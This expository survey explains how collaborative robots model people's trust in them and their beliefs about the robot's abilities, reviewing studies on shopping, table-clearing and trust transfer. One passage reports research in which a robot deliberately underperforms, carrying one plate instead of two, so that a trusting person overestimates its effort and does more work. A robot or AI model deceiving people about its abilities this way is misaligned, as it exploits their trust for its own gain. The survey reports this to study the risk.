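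The third belief is the part of M_h^R about what the robot can do, and its default describes Dana. The list changes every round, so the robot resets θ but keeps what it has learned about abilities. Lee and colleagues call the whole model a TICC-POMDP. TICC stands for trust, intent, capability and calibration. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning model for an agent that can't observe everything relevant and has to work with probabilities.

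The robot needs ψ partly because a person's abilities affect what her actions reveal about the list. Suppose two lists are equally likely, and only one includes a bottle of cleaning fluid. Suppose also that a person with that list who can pick up bottles would reach for one on half of her turns. If she doesn't reach for a bottle in two turns, a robot that thinks she can pick up anything lowers the probability of the bottle list from 0.5 to 0.125/0.625, or 0.2. But if she can't pick up bottles, the probability should stay at 0.5, because those two turns give no evidence about whether she wants one.

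### Separating ability from physics

When the robot decides to pick up some sweets, the model first works out whether it succeeds, and then what this does to the bag. The first step depends on ability and the second on physics. Once the robot and the person have each chosen an action, the probability of a particular result is

P(robot's outcome | robot's choice) × P(person's outcome | person's choice, ψ) × P(new state | both outcomes).

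The robot knows its own abilities and the physics, so the only ability it has to learn is in the middle factor. Separating the factors also lets the robot reuse what it learns. If the person fails to pick up a bottle in one round, the robot can use that observation in the next round, even with a different list and a half-full bag.

The robot stores both ability beliefs, φ and ψ, as counts of successes and failures with each item. The counts begin with imagined attempts that represent the starting belief. After each real attempt, the robot adds one to the item's success or failure count, in φ if the robot made the attempt and in ψ if the person did. The expected chance of success is the number of successes divided by the total number of attempts, including the imagined ones, as it was for the two newcomers who watched a robot drop boxes.

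### Rewarding the robot for being understood

The robot earns a reward for filling the bag correctly, and a second one, the *calibration reward*, when φ is close to its true abilities. Lee and colleagues tried several measures of closeness and found that a simple one worked well. For each possible outcome, the robot takes the smaller of the believed and the true probability, then adds these up:

overlap = Σ min(p_i, q_i).

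The result is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

The robot can raise this score by showing what it can't do. It has a special action that always counts as a failure, which in the experiment was hovering its hand above the sweets. The person has a matching gesture for an item she wants but can't pick up. The robot's gesture avoids a real accident, but it uses up a turn.

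In the following example, the robot can never pick up sweets, and it gets a good yellow cup rather than a faulty one 80% of the time. The person behaves as if she had already seen nine successes and one failure with each item. These starting counts are invented because the paper's appendix doesn't give any. The robot and the person both find out immediately whether a cup is good, and a gesture counts as one failure.

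| Round | What the robot does | Sweets: her estimate (overlap) | Yellow cups: her estimate (overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 9/10 = 0.90 (0.10) | 9/10 = 0.90 (0.90) |
| 1 | Drops the sweets once; gets one good cup and one faulty | 9/11 = 0.82 (0.18) | 10/12 = 0.83 (0.97) |
| 2 | Gestures twice; gets two good cups | 9/13 = 0.69 (0.31) | 12/14 = 0.86 (0.94) |
| 3 | Gestures three times; gets one good cup and one faulty | 9/16 = 0.56 (0.44) | 13/16 = 0.81 (0.99) |

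After one failure and five gestures, she still thinks the robot has a better than even chance of succeeding with the sweets. It would take 80 failures to bring her estimate down to 0.10. If she had started with the same optimism but a pseudo-count of only one (0.9 successes and 0.1 failures), the same six demonstrations would have brought it down to about 0.13. The starting counts therefore largely determine how much teaching the robot thinks it has to do. A run of good luck can also make her view less accurate, as happened with the yellow cups in round 2.

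The example follows Lee and colleagues in assuming that the person revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Every failure then adds the same amount to the count, regardless of when it happens or whether she understands the reason for it. In practice, someone who sees a robot hover over the sweets and give up might conclude at once that it can't pick them up.

An earlier model allows for such sudden learning. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) assume that each time the robot takes an action, the person either learns that action's true payoffs, with a fixed probability, or learns nothing. If that probability is 0.5, she has a 0.875 chance of having learned them after three demonstrations. The robot can fail on purpose, for instance by knocking a bin off a table so that she moves it out of the way next time. They prove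 that if the robot can tell whether she has learned, it should never go back to exploring after it has successfully revealed an action's payoffs, so any lessons that hurt immediate performance should come at the beginning. In an experiment with people, teams performed better with this model than with policies that assumed the person would adapt completely to the robot.

### Making the gesture clear

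A gesture of inability has to show what the robot is trying to do and why it can't. Lee and colleagues cite Kwon, Huang and Dragan's *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018) for such gestures. When a cup is too heavy for that paper's robot to lift, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, imitating the movement the hand would have made. A program finds this motion by keeping the hand still and making the rest of the arm follow the hand's intended path as closely as possible. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns more slowly, and repeats the whole motion twice.

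Kwon and colleagues showed 120 people videos of a robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new motions, and half saw the robot repeatedly reach for the object and pull back. Of those who saw the new motions, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failures. The cause of the failure was harder to convey. Among five possible causes, viewers gave the correct one an average rank of 1.98 with the new motions and 3.02 without them.

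What people think caused a failure affects what they expect next. Someone who thinks the robot's battery has died will expect it to manage the cup after a recharge, but someone who thinks the cup is too heavy won't. φ can't represent this difference because it has only one failure count for each item. Kwon and colleagues' method also doesn't cover failures to grasp an object, which is probably the kind of trouble a robot has with small sweets.

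### Why reward accuracy?

A robot that models a person's beliefs can also use them against her. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot and a person setting a table. Each would rather the other carried the plates. The robot could easily bring two plates at a time, but brings only one. A trusting person concludes that carrying more is hard for it, and brings the next two herself.

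In the paper's calculation, the robot and the person each get a point for every plate on the table and lose points for the plates they carry themselves. If the person knows the robot's true penalty for carrying, which is 0.2, the robot carries four plates and scores 2.4, and she scores 4. If the robot misleads her into estimating the penalty at 2/3, it scores 2.8 and she scores 2.

In the shopping task, the robot and the person share the reward for filling the bag, so the robot has less to gain from misleading her. But the shared reward gives it no reason to correct her mistakes about its abilities when they don't affect the current list. The calibration reward does, which could help on later lists. It would also address the problem of the commander who approved a route without learning that the robot's hands were broken, if the robot's estimate of the commander's view was right.

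### How φ affects the plan

To choose a move, the robot simulates many ways the rest of the round could go. For each possible list, it keeps track of how well things turned out after each move the person might make. It predicts her next move from

V_θ + c √(log N_θ / n_θ),

where V_θ is the average result of the move if θ is the true list, n_θ is how often the simulations have tried that move, and N_θ is how often they have reached the point where she chooses. The second term gives a bonus to moves that the simulations have rarely tried, and c sets its size.

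This formula doesn't contain φ. As Lee and colleagues describe the search, it also simulates the outcomes of the robot's actions using the robot's true abilities, not the person's beliefs about them. The simulated person therefore seems to choose as if she knew what the robot could do. A real optimist might leave the sweets to the robot, but the search wouldn't predict this. If so, φ affects the robot's choices mainly through the calibration reward, which encourages the robot to correct her view without predicting how that view would affect her actions.

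### The experiment with a real robot

Lee and colleagues first tested the system with simulated shoppers. They compared it with a standard planner that inferred the list but had no model of ability and no calibration reward. With ten possible lists and five types of item, the new system's average reward was about 0.79 in the first five rounds and 0.90 in the next five, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for the standard planner. Knowing the partners' abilities was especially useful in this simulation because, for every item, one partner always succeeded and the other succeeded at most 10% of the time. According to the published code, clear-nus' *TICC-MCP*, the person's success rates for the five items were 0%, 100%, 10%, 0% and 100%, while the robot's were 100%, 0%, 100%, 100% and 10%.

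The researchers then recruited 28 people from a university and assigned 14 to each planner. Each person worked with a real Fetch robot at a table with four types of item:

- The person couldn't pick up the corrosive cleaning agent.
- The robot couldn't pick up the sweets.
- Half of the yellow cups were faulty, with marks visible only under ultraviolet light. The person had a 50% chance of picking a good one, and the robot had an 80% chance.
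- The green cups were the fourth type, and the paper mentions no difficulty with them for either side.

The lists had eight or nine items, and the participant and the robot had six turns each, so the participant couldn't complete a list alone. The robot moved first. Participants knew their own abilities and the list, and could earn a bonus of up to a dollar for completing it. They practised with a human demonstrator in the robot's place, then played five rounds with the robot, each with a new list.

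The researchers excluded four people because they said after the last round that the robot was worse than they were at picking up the bottle of cleaning agent, even though they couldn't pick it up at all. These participants may have been careless or misread the question. But the rule also removes anyone who still badly underestimated the robot after five rounds, so the remaining participants' views could be more accurate than the whole group's.

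Among the other 24, those with the new system earned significantly higher average rewards over the last three rounds (p = 0.002). If the two groups were still equal in size, the difference was about 1.4 standard deviations, which is large. Those with the new system earned more in each of these rounds, but the difference was significant only in round 4 (p = 0.124 in round 3, 0.009 in round 4 and 0.103 in round 5). The average is better evidence than any single round because results for single rounds are unstable with so few people.

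At the end, participants with the new system also agreed more strongly that they trusted the robot to collaborate with them (p = 0.037). This result is weaker, because it was one of four questions and wouldn't pass the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers used for the rewards. The groups' answers didn't differ significantly on whether the robot trusted them, understood their abilities or could infer their intentions. The result for abilities is surprising, since only one of the robots had a model of the participants' abilities.

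### Did participants' views of the robot improve?

The overlap between φ and the robot's true abilities rose over the five rounds, and Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the robot influenced what participants believed. The rise alone is weak evidence of that, because φ is only the robot's estimate of those beliefs, and the robot updates it by counting its own successes and failures. As the robot keeps acting, φ tends to approach its true abilities even if the person isn't watching.

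Participants' own answers are better evidence. Before the first round and after every round, they said whether the robot was better than them, worse or equally good at picking up each item. Their answers gradually became more accurate. But the question was too coarse to show whether the numbers in φ were right. Someone who thought the robot picked good yellow cups 60% of the time would give the same correct answer as someone who thought it never picked a faulty one.

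The robot also had no way to correct φ if it started out wrong. It began with the same assumption about everyone, and its count rule used only its own results. This is the open-loop modelling that Brooks and Szafir criticize. Suppose Owen joins the experiment convinced that the robot can't lift bottles. The robot assumes that he already expects it to succeed, so it gets almost no calibration reward for showing him that it can. It might still correct his mistake by picking up bottles for the list, but only by accident. The experiment could have used the answers collected before round 1 to set a more accurate starting φ for each participant.

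### What made the difference?

The standard planner lacked ψ as well as φ and the calibration reward, so the experiment can't show how much the robot gained from tracking the person's view of it. Much of the improvement could have come from learning her abilities. A robot that has learned she can't pick up the cleaning agent can fetch it for her, and won't conclude that she doesn't want any, even if it doesn't track what she thinks of it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a third robot that learned her abilities but had no φ or calibration reward.

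Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, tested a related system, a robot that helps a person cross a frozen lake on a grid and can block or override moves that look unsafe. The robot estimates how likely the person is to accept its interventions, and updates this estimate when she accepts or opposes one. In a similar comparison, run only in simulation, it did better than a version with no model of the person. With real people, the researchers compared it with a fixed rule and with a version designed to make the team fail, so that study doesn't isolate the model's effect either.

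Natarajan and colleagues' robot can correct a wrong first guess, since it learns from what the person does. But it doesn't learn why she refuses its help. She may think it can't detect thin ice, or she may prefer her own route, and a demonstration would help only in the first case. A robot would need something like φ to tell these two reasons apart, and would have to update it from her behaviour as well as its own results.

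Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, come closer to measuring what an agent gains by tracking a person's view of it. In their experiment, a person teaches a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards, such as red cards in one bin and blue in the other. The teacher has to judge when the agent has learned the rule, and if she misjudges what it knows, she gives unhelpful examples or stops too early. The agent allows for imperfect reasoning by considering several models of the teacher, including ones in which she pays too much attention to cards that resemble the rule, or expects the agent's replies to be about the rule she has in mind. It gives more weight to the models that predict her choices.

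The agent normally makes one statement about what it is unsure of. When the teacher seems to be wrong about what the agent knows, the agent adds a second statement, such as "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape". Two other agents did not use a model of the teacher's beliefs to choose what to say, but they could also make two statements at a time. One did so whenever the full system would have, and the other did so at random. The comparison could therefore separate the effect of what the agent said from the effect of when it added a second statement.

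Thirty people taught all three agents. After two-statement replies, they chose more informative cards with the full system than with either alternative, so the content of its replies helped. Its timing also helped, since after one-statement replies, which had the same form in all three conditions, people chose more informative cards with both agents that used that timing than with the random one. The effect on the whole lesson was smaller. People needed fewer cards with the full system than with the agent that copied its timing (p < 0.044), but the overall difference among the three agents was only marginally significant. They rated the full system's feedback as more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others), but weren't significantly more confident that they understood what it knew.

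These results concern what an agent knows, which a teacher can't see. A person can see a shopping robot fail to pick something up, so she may learn its limits just by working beside it, and the robot might gain less from tracking what she thinks it can do. Tracking would help more where an ability rarely comes up, or where a failed attempt is too dangerous to use as a demonstration.

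## How people revise their estimate of a robot after its first successes and failures

The shopping robot assumed that its partner kept a tally of its failures with the sweets, adding one for each failure whatever the cause, and that these failures didn't change her view of its ability with the cups. A betting experiment gives some idea of how well this describes people. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 326 people to bet on a robot arm before they had seen it move, and again after its first attempts.

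### Betting on a robot arm

The arm had to put a disposable water bottle in a bin. Before watching each video of an attempt, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or the toss of a fair coin, and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. The researchers used this rating as the score and made it negative for bets on the coin, so scores ran from −5 to 5. Participants made the first bet from a photograph and a description of the task, so it measured their initial view of the robot.

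The first video showed a clean success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed immediately by a success. The table gives the average change in score from the first bet to the second.

| What the robot did | Video ended there | Robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle with a closed gripper | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
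| Mistake: put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | +1.31 |

People's estimate of the robot fell less when it smoothly handled the wrong object than when it fumbled the right one. One participant who saw the robot put the stapler in the bin concluded that it could move things but might not pick the right item. The thermos result partly reflects a misunderstanding, because 42% of those who saw that video thought the robot had completed its task. The evidence that the five failures had different effects is also weak (p = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). The difference between videos that ended in failure and those that ended in success is much clearer, and the six kinds of video that ended in success had statistically indistinguishable effects.

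Everyone then watched two more successes. By the end, every group's average score was higher than at the start, and 95% of participants favoured the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored lower than the rest (3.88 against 4.58). No money depended on this last answer, so it is a little less reliable than the bets.

### Do failures weigh more than successes?

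A person who simply counted successes and failures could also end up above their starting point, because two successes and one failure pull an estimate towards 2/3. After the three videos, a sceptic who began with one imagined success and one imagined failure would go from 0.50 to 0.60 (3/5). Dana, who began with nine imagined successes and one imagined failure, would go from 0.90 to about 0.85 (11/13).

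A failure can also seem to carry more weight than a success when a person counts both equally. If p is the starting estimate and n the pseudo-count, a success raises the estimate by (1 − p)/(n + 1) and a failure lowers it by p/(n + 1). At a starting estimate of 0.75, a failure therefore moves the estimate three times as far as a success. In the betting study, videos that ended in failure lowered the score by 1.64 on average and the others raised it by 1.12, which is roughly what equal counting would produce from a starting estimate of 0.6. Equal counting explains the reaction to the slip less well. It would require a starting estimate above 0.7 to produce such a strong reaction, and two later successes would then not have returned the estimate to its starting value. This comparison is rough because betting scores aren't probabilities, but it suggests that the kind of failure mattered more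 here than any general penalty for failing.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) assumes that each failure has 1.5 times the impact of a success, the same ratio as its benchmark from a meta-analysis. When the robot succeeded 90% of the time, the simulated people's total losses of trust were only 13% of their gains, because failures were rare. A designer could therefore get the weights wrong and still predict long-run trust in a reliable robot fairly well, but the error would show in predictions for the first few attempts.

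### Disagreements about errors and their order

Studies conflict on which failures do the most harm. Violette and colleagues cite an experiment in which slips and mistakes affected trust equally when a robot approached people. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, cite another in which cognitive errors, such as forgetting a person's preferences, were more damaging than physical ones, such as clumsy navigation, roughly the reverse of the betting result. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. Whether an arm will move a bottle depends largely on its grip, whereas a robot that forgets what someone likes has failed at the part of its job that concerns that person.

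Researchers also disagree about how the order of events affects trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that successes changed trust more when they came early, and Manor and colleagues cite research in which initial errors led to a lasting decline. Violette and colleagues instead cite evidence of recency bias, which gives the latest events more influence. A tally can't represent either pattern, because it gives the same total in any order. The order effect determines how long a bad first morning would reduce trust in a household robot.

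A robot's behaviour around a failure also changes how much the failure affects trust. Manor and colleagues had 80 students search a field for cubes with a remotely controlled robot dog. For some students, the dog followed them around and danced when they found a useful cube. Students whose attentive dog searched badly trusted its abilities about as much as students whose dog searched well. Without the attentive behaviour, poor searching sharply reduced trust.

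An apology restores only part of the trust a robot loses when it fails. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 30 people in which a four-legged robot failed to deliver building materials, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost, or 38% when the task was to gather information. Most of the recovery was in their ratings of the robot's interaction and communication, while their ratings of its competence recovered only partially. A robot that estimates trust only from task outcomes would miss these effects. If it tracks only general trust, it might wrongly conclude that an apology had restored people's confidence in its ability to do the task.

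### Why a correction doesn't always mean distrust

A robot can't ask for a bet before every action, so it has to infer a person's estimate from behaviour. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found that taking over from the robot can be a sign of confidence in it, even though it looks like doubt.

Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could grab the arm and redirect it at any time. They thought the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed a fixed script. They also thought they would earn more if it succeeded. Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and in 25% for the others.

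People corrected the competent robot sooner than the poor one, as long as its movements didn't disguise its target, although the researchers had expected them to leave it alone for longer. When it took the most direct path, people stepped in with 14% of the path left on average, compared with 5% for the poor robot. They also corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the poor robot's. They failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's attempts that were going wrong, compared with 2.8% of the competent robot's.

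Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the poorly performing one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue could also explain the missed corrections, since the poorly performing robot needed correcting three times as often. But participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, the opposite of what we'd expect from fatigue. The results on timing are less reliable than those on missed and needless corrections, because the analysis treated about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent.

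A robot that lowered its estimate of a person's trust after every correction would thus make its worst errors with people who expect a lot of it. It would do better to consider its own record. If most of its attempts have succeeded, an early correction may mean that the person noticed a small departure from its usual standard. Owen's interventions have a different cause, because he takes the box before the robot has any record. They also tend to leave his opinion unchanged. In the model used in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a person with low trust who takes manual control of a medicine delivery is certain to have low trust afterwards.

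### Setting the agent a test

People also give an agent work to find out what it can do, as the reporter in Shenzhen did with the damp cloth. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, observed this in a form of chess with two players on each side. One partner, the "brain", names a type of piece, and the other, the "hand", chooses a move with it. The 21 participants could swap roles with their AI partner on every turn. They didn't know that it played like an intermediate club player, including the mistakes.

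Several participants assumed at first that the AI was competent, and one with a low rating reasoned that it was probably the better player. Some then used turns with an obvious answer as tests. When a piece was under threat, one participant let the AI name the piece to move, to see whether it would notice the threat. An agent that took this choice at face value might infer that the player needed help with an easy move.

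Players revised their views of the same AI partner in very different ways, and some changed strategy after only a few odd moves. One said that an early move that lost a knight led them to try to limit what the AI could do for the rest of the game. Two others decided that the AI was playing badly on purpose, and one of them reasoned that it played too well at other times for its blunders to be accidental. Another participant couldn't judge the AI's moves and kept relying on it in case it was planning further ahead. These accounts come from interviews after the game, so they show how players explained their choices and may leave out tests they had forgotten.

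### What people do with a success rate

A newcomer might not need to test a robot that came with a record of its performance. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how non-experts use such records for robots run by foundation models, large learned models that can attempt many different tasks on request. They recruited 112 people online and showed them 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator. For each task, participants saw some combination of four facts: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts for a similar task it had already tried. Participants then said what they expected and watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing.

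Higher success rates made people more comfortable with the robot doing the task at home. Descriptions of failures didn't, but most participants still found them useful. In a smaller study with 14 people and a real robot that shelved soup cans, one person worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor, a consequence of failure that a success rate of 80% doesn't describe.

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and even with it they were right only 61.9% of the time. Predicting success every time would have done slightly better, because the robots' average success rate was about 66% and the researchers chose each video to match the true rate. The low score is partly due to the scoring method, which counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. But people were also overconfident, since the average estimated success rate was only about 76% when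 they reported the highest confidence.

Thirty-one participants preferred real results from similar tasks, and 30 preferred the robot's own estimates. Nineteen said real results helped only if the tasks were similar enough, and one of them would ignore results from a dissimilar task and rely on intuition. A robot that reports its past results can't assume that every listener will revise their estimate in the same way, or at all.

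### From one task to the next

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, measured how similar tasks must be for trust to transfer between them. The 32 participants took part in two separate experiments, one with a Fetch robot that did household tasks and one with a simulated self-driving car. In each, they first sorted 12 tasks by kind and difficulty, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot or car with three of them. They then watched two demonstrations, both successes or both failures, and gave new ratings.

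After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in an unseen task of the same kind was within 0.28 points of their trust in the task they had watched. For a task of the other kind, such as steering around obstacles when they had watched the robot pick up cups, the gap was 1.78 points. Trust in the other kind still changed, but by less. After participants saw the car succeed at a manoeuvre, their trust in easier manoeuvres differed from their trust in that one by 1.25 points, and their trust in harder ones differed by 2.43. Distrust seemed to spread the other way, from easy tasks to hard ones, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

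Similarity alone can't explain the effect of difficulty, because it is the same in both directions: a glass cup is as similar to a plastic cup as the plastic one is to the glass one. One of Soh and colleagues' models accounts for difficulty by adding imagined past experiences, which give each task its own starting estimate. A task that looks hard starts with a low estimate and needs more evidence to raise it. The model learns these experiences from all the people in its training data, so they describe an average newcomer. It then uses each real observation to update its estimates for other tasks according to their similarity, which it learns from the task descriptions.

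On household tasks, this model's predictions for new people were off by 0.161 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with a single trust value for all tasks was off by 0.182, and a model that never changed its prediction was off by 0.249. Most of the improvement over the model that never updated came from updating at all, and a smaller part came from distinguishing between tasks. The descriptions can also mislead a model, and one predicted that people would give a robot 0.83 for its ability to navigate to the moon.

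People carry their beliefs about what a robot is trying to do over to new tasks separately from their beliefs about its abilities. Xie, Bodala and colleagues, in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), had people decide whether to let a simulated drone choose where to search for targets. The drone could be skilled or unskilled, and cautious or risk-seeking. Participants then judged it on two new tasks without seeing any results. Mapping needed the same skill in bad weather but involved no choice between risks, while firefighting involved the same kind of risk but needed a different skill.

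Among the 200 people who thought they were working with a robot, ratings of its ability changed less between searching and mapping (0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) than between searching and firefighting (0.17). Ratings of its appetite for risk showed the opposite pattern, changing by 0.22 between searching and mapping and by 0.16 between searching and firefighting. The difference for ability is small, but both beliefs affected whether people handed over control. People who liked risk were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought liked risk too, and cautious people were less willing to delegate to such a drone.

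People can also easily confuse the two beliefs. The unskilled, cautious drone chose easy locations and so succeeded fairly often, and 22.5% of those who worked with it described it as highly capable and cautious. A robot that avoids hard tasks may lead people to overestimate how well it would do on them.

People may lose little trust in a robot that acts inexplicably if they see it succeed, at least the first time. In an experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, a robot had to put a purple block in a bowl. It ignored the one within easy reach and dug out another from under two red blocks. The 21 people who watched trusted the robot more overall afterwards, although their trust in the way it worked didn't rise significantly.

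### What a model of the person needs

Three changes would let the shopping robot's tally represent most of these findings. For a given task, let S and F be the person's imagined successes and failures at the start. Each attempt i that they see has a similarity to the task, s_i, between 0 and 1, and a weight, w_i, that depends on whether it succeeded and, if not, on how it failed. The person's estimate is then

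(S + Σ_successes s_i w_i) / (S + F + Σ_all s_i w_i).

Suppose a newcomer has no strong opinion about whether a robot can carry a glass vase, so S and F are both 1. He sees it carry two plastic cups, each with a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and then drop a mug, with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 1.5. His estimate is 2.6/4.95, or 0.53. If the robot had brought the wrong mug instead of dropping one, and he gave that mistake a weight of 0.3, his estimate would be 2.6/3.87, or 0.67. The plain tally gives 0.60 in both cases. These numbers are invented, and the formula still ignores order, apologies and intentions.

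The evidence is strongest for the effect of a person's starting estimate. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) found that prior beliefs about a robot's competence strongly bias how people judge it, and that this influence fades as they see more of its behaviour. The household and driving experiments also provide good evidence that similarity between tasks matters. The evidence that people weight successes and failures differently is weaker. A model fitted to drone operators uses separate weights, but counting successes and failures equally can produce much of the apparent asymmetry. The evidence is weakest for giving different kinds of failure different weights, because the studies disagree about which kind is worse.

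A robot would also struggle to learn all this from one newcomer. Suppose a newcomer puts its chance of success at 0.40 after seeing it drop something. They may have started at 0.50, with two imagined successes and two failures, and given the slip a weight of 1. Or they may have started at 0.75, with three imagined successes and one failure, and given it a weight of 3.5. After one more success, their estimate would be 0.50 in the first case and 0.47 in the second, so the robot could hardly tell which was true. It could tell if it had asked what they expected before it picked anything up, as Violette and colleagues did with the first bet.

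## A table-clearing robot that starts with the safe objects

A robot that can't ask people for a first bet can still learn from what they let it do. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to a robot arm that clears a table with a person beside it. The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the arm moves towards an object, the person either stays put or picks it up herself. The arm could handle everything on the table, but inexperienced participants often stopped it from moving the glass because they thought it was too risky.

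The team scores points for each object:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

### Trust as a hidden number

The robot treats the person's trust as a whole number from 1 to 7 that it can't observe, and keeps a probability for each value. Like the shopping robot, it plans with a POMDP, which Chen and colleagues call the trust-POMDP. It learned its rules for how trust changes from other people, instead of assuming a rule as the shopping robot did. In the first version of the paper, 76 people watched videos of the robot online and chose whether to step in. They answered four questions about their trust in the robot before the first object and after each one. The extended paper, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, added a session in which the robot often failed,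 bringing the total to 222 people.

The first learned rule describes how trust changes. After an outcome e, such as a success with a bottle, the new level of trust follows a normal distribution with the mean

α_e × old trust + β_e.

Each combination of object and outcome has its own α and β. With invented values of 0.9 for both after a success, trust rises from 3 to 3.6, or from 6 to 6.3. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4 after a failure, trust falls from 3 to 2.2, or from 6 to 4. In the real data too, people with high trust generally gained less from a success and lost more from a failure. When people stepped in, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly.

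The second rule predicts whether the person will stay put. Her trust determines b, the probability she gives the robot of succeeding with the object. The probability that she stays put is then

S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure),

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The robot also needs starting probabilities for the seven levels of trust. Chen and colleagues don't explain where these came from, though the questionnaires that people filled in before the first object would have been an obvious source.

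### One run, object by object

In a sample run, the robot starts with a low estimate of the person's trust and reaches for a bottle. She doesn't intervene, and it succeeds. The robot now has two reasons to raise its estimate: a person who trusts it is more likely to let it act, and a success usually increases trust. It takes the second and third bottles, then the can. By the fifth step, it assigns enough probability to high trust that it reaches for the glass, and she lets it take that too.

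The comparison robot reaches for the glass first, and a person with low trust stops it. Its planner also expects people to step in, but it assumes that their belief about each object never changes. Under that assumption, waiting can't make them more willing to let the robot take the glass. The planner counts each point for 1% less with every step, so it starts with the object that offers the most points.

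### What staying put reveals

Starting with a bottle protects the team if the robot has overestimated the person's trust. If she takes the bottle away, the team misses out on 1 point, compared with 3 for the glass. But her decision to let the robot take a bottle is weak evidence about her trust. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to be a doubter, who puts its chance of success with any object at 0.5, or a believer, who puts it at 0.9. The second rule then gives these results:

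| Object | Doubter stays put | Believer stays put | Probability she is a believer if she stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 62% | 71% | 53% |
| Can | 27% | 80% | 75% |
| Glass | 5% | 86% | 95% |

If watching the robot didn't change her mind, letting it take three bottles in a row would raise the probability that she is a believer only to about 60%. The fitted model relates trust to b separately for each object, so its figures would differ, but participants tended to let the robot take bottles even when their trust was low. Most of the rise in the robot's estimate during the first three steps therefore probably comes from the first rule, which predicts how much an average person's trust grows after a success. Someone who lets the robot take the bottles because she doesn't care about them, and learns nothing from watching, would mislead the robot.

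The can is a better test of the robot's estimate because a mistake with it matters to her. In the sample run, the robot gets this test before it reaches for the glass. The result is still uncertain, since people sometimes step in because they expect a lot of a robot, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes.

### The experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the two planners on 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot. The robot always succeeded, and neither planner received participants' answers about trust. Teams with the trust-POMDP scored significantly more points both online (p = 0.006) and with the real robot (p = 0.004). The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 with the real robot, but the second figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten people per group.

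The gain came from fewer interventions. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than with the other planner. With the real robot, nobody stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass were 71% lower. Average trust rose similarly with both planners, so the trust-POMDP did better because it reached for the glass after trust had risen, not because it made people trust it more overall.

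These results are good evidence for moving the safe objects first, but weaker evidence for estimating each person's trust, because the experiments didn't test a robot that always took the bottles, then the can, then the glass. Such a robot might have done just as well. The trust model was also only slightly better than the model with fixed beliefs at predicting when people would step in (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), and people varied a lot.

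The best order also depends on how trust grows. When the researchers changed the model so that early successes counted for more than later ones, the new plan had the robot take the can second instead of fourth. This order builds trust faster, but the robot has less time to discover that a user distrusts it before it attempts something she cares about.

### The cost with a trusting person

If someone trusts the robot from the start and lets it take everything, either order earns 8 points before discounting. With the 1% discount per step, starting with the glass earns 7.89 points and starting with the bottles earns 7.79. The cautious order, bottles first, therefore earns about 0.10 points less, or a little over 1%. An intervention on the glass loses about 3 points, so starting with the bottles earns more on average if it prevents such an intervention in more than about one run in thirty.

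The robot loses this little by starting with the bottles because it had to clear them anyway. If it moved bottles that could have stayed where they were, just to build trust, an owner who already trusted it would wait through three pointless actions. On a table with only a wine glass, it would have no safe object to start with. The discount is also right only if the person hardly cares about the order, and they might care if a child were reaching for the glass.

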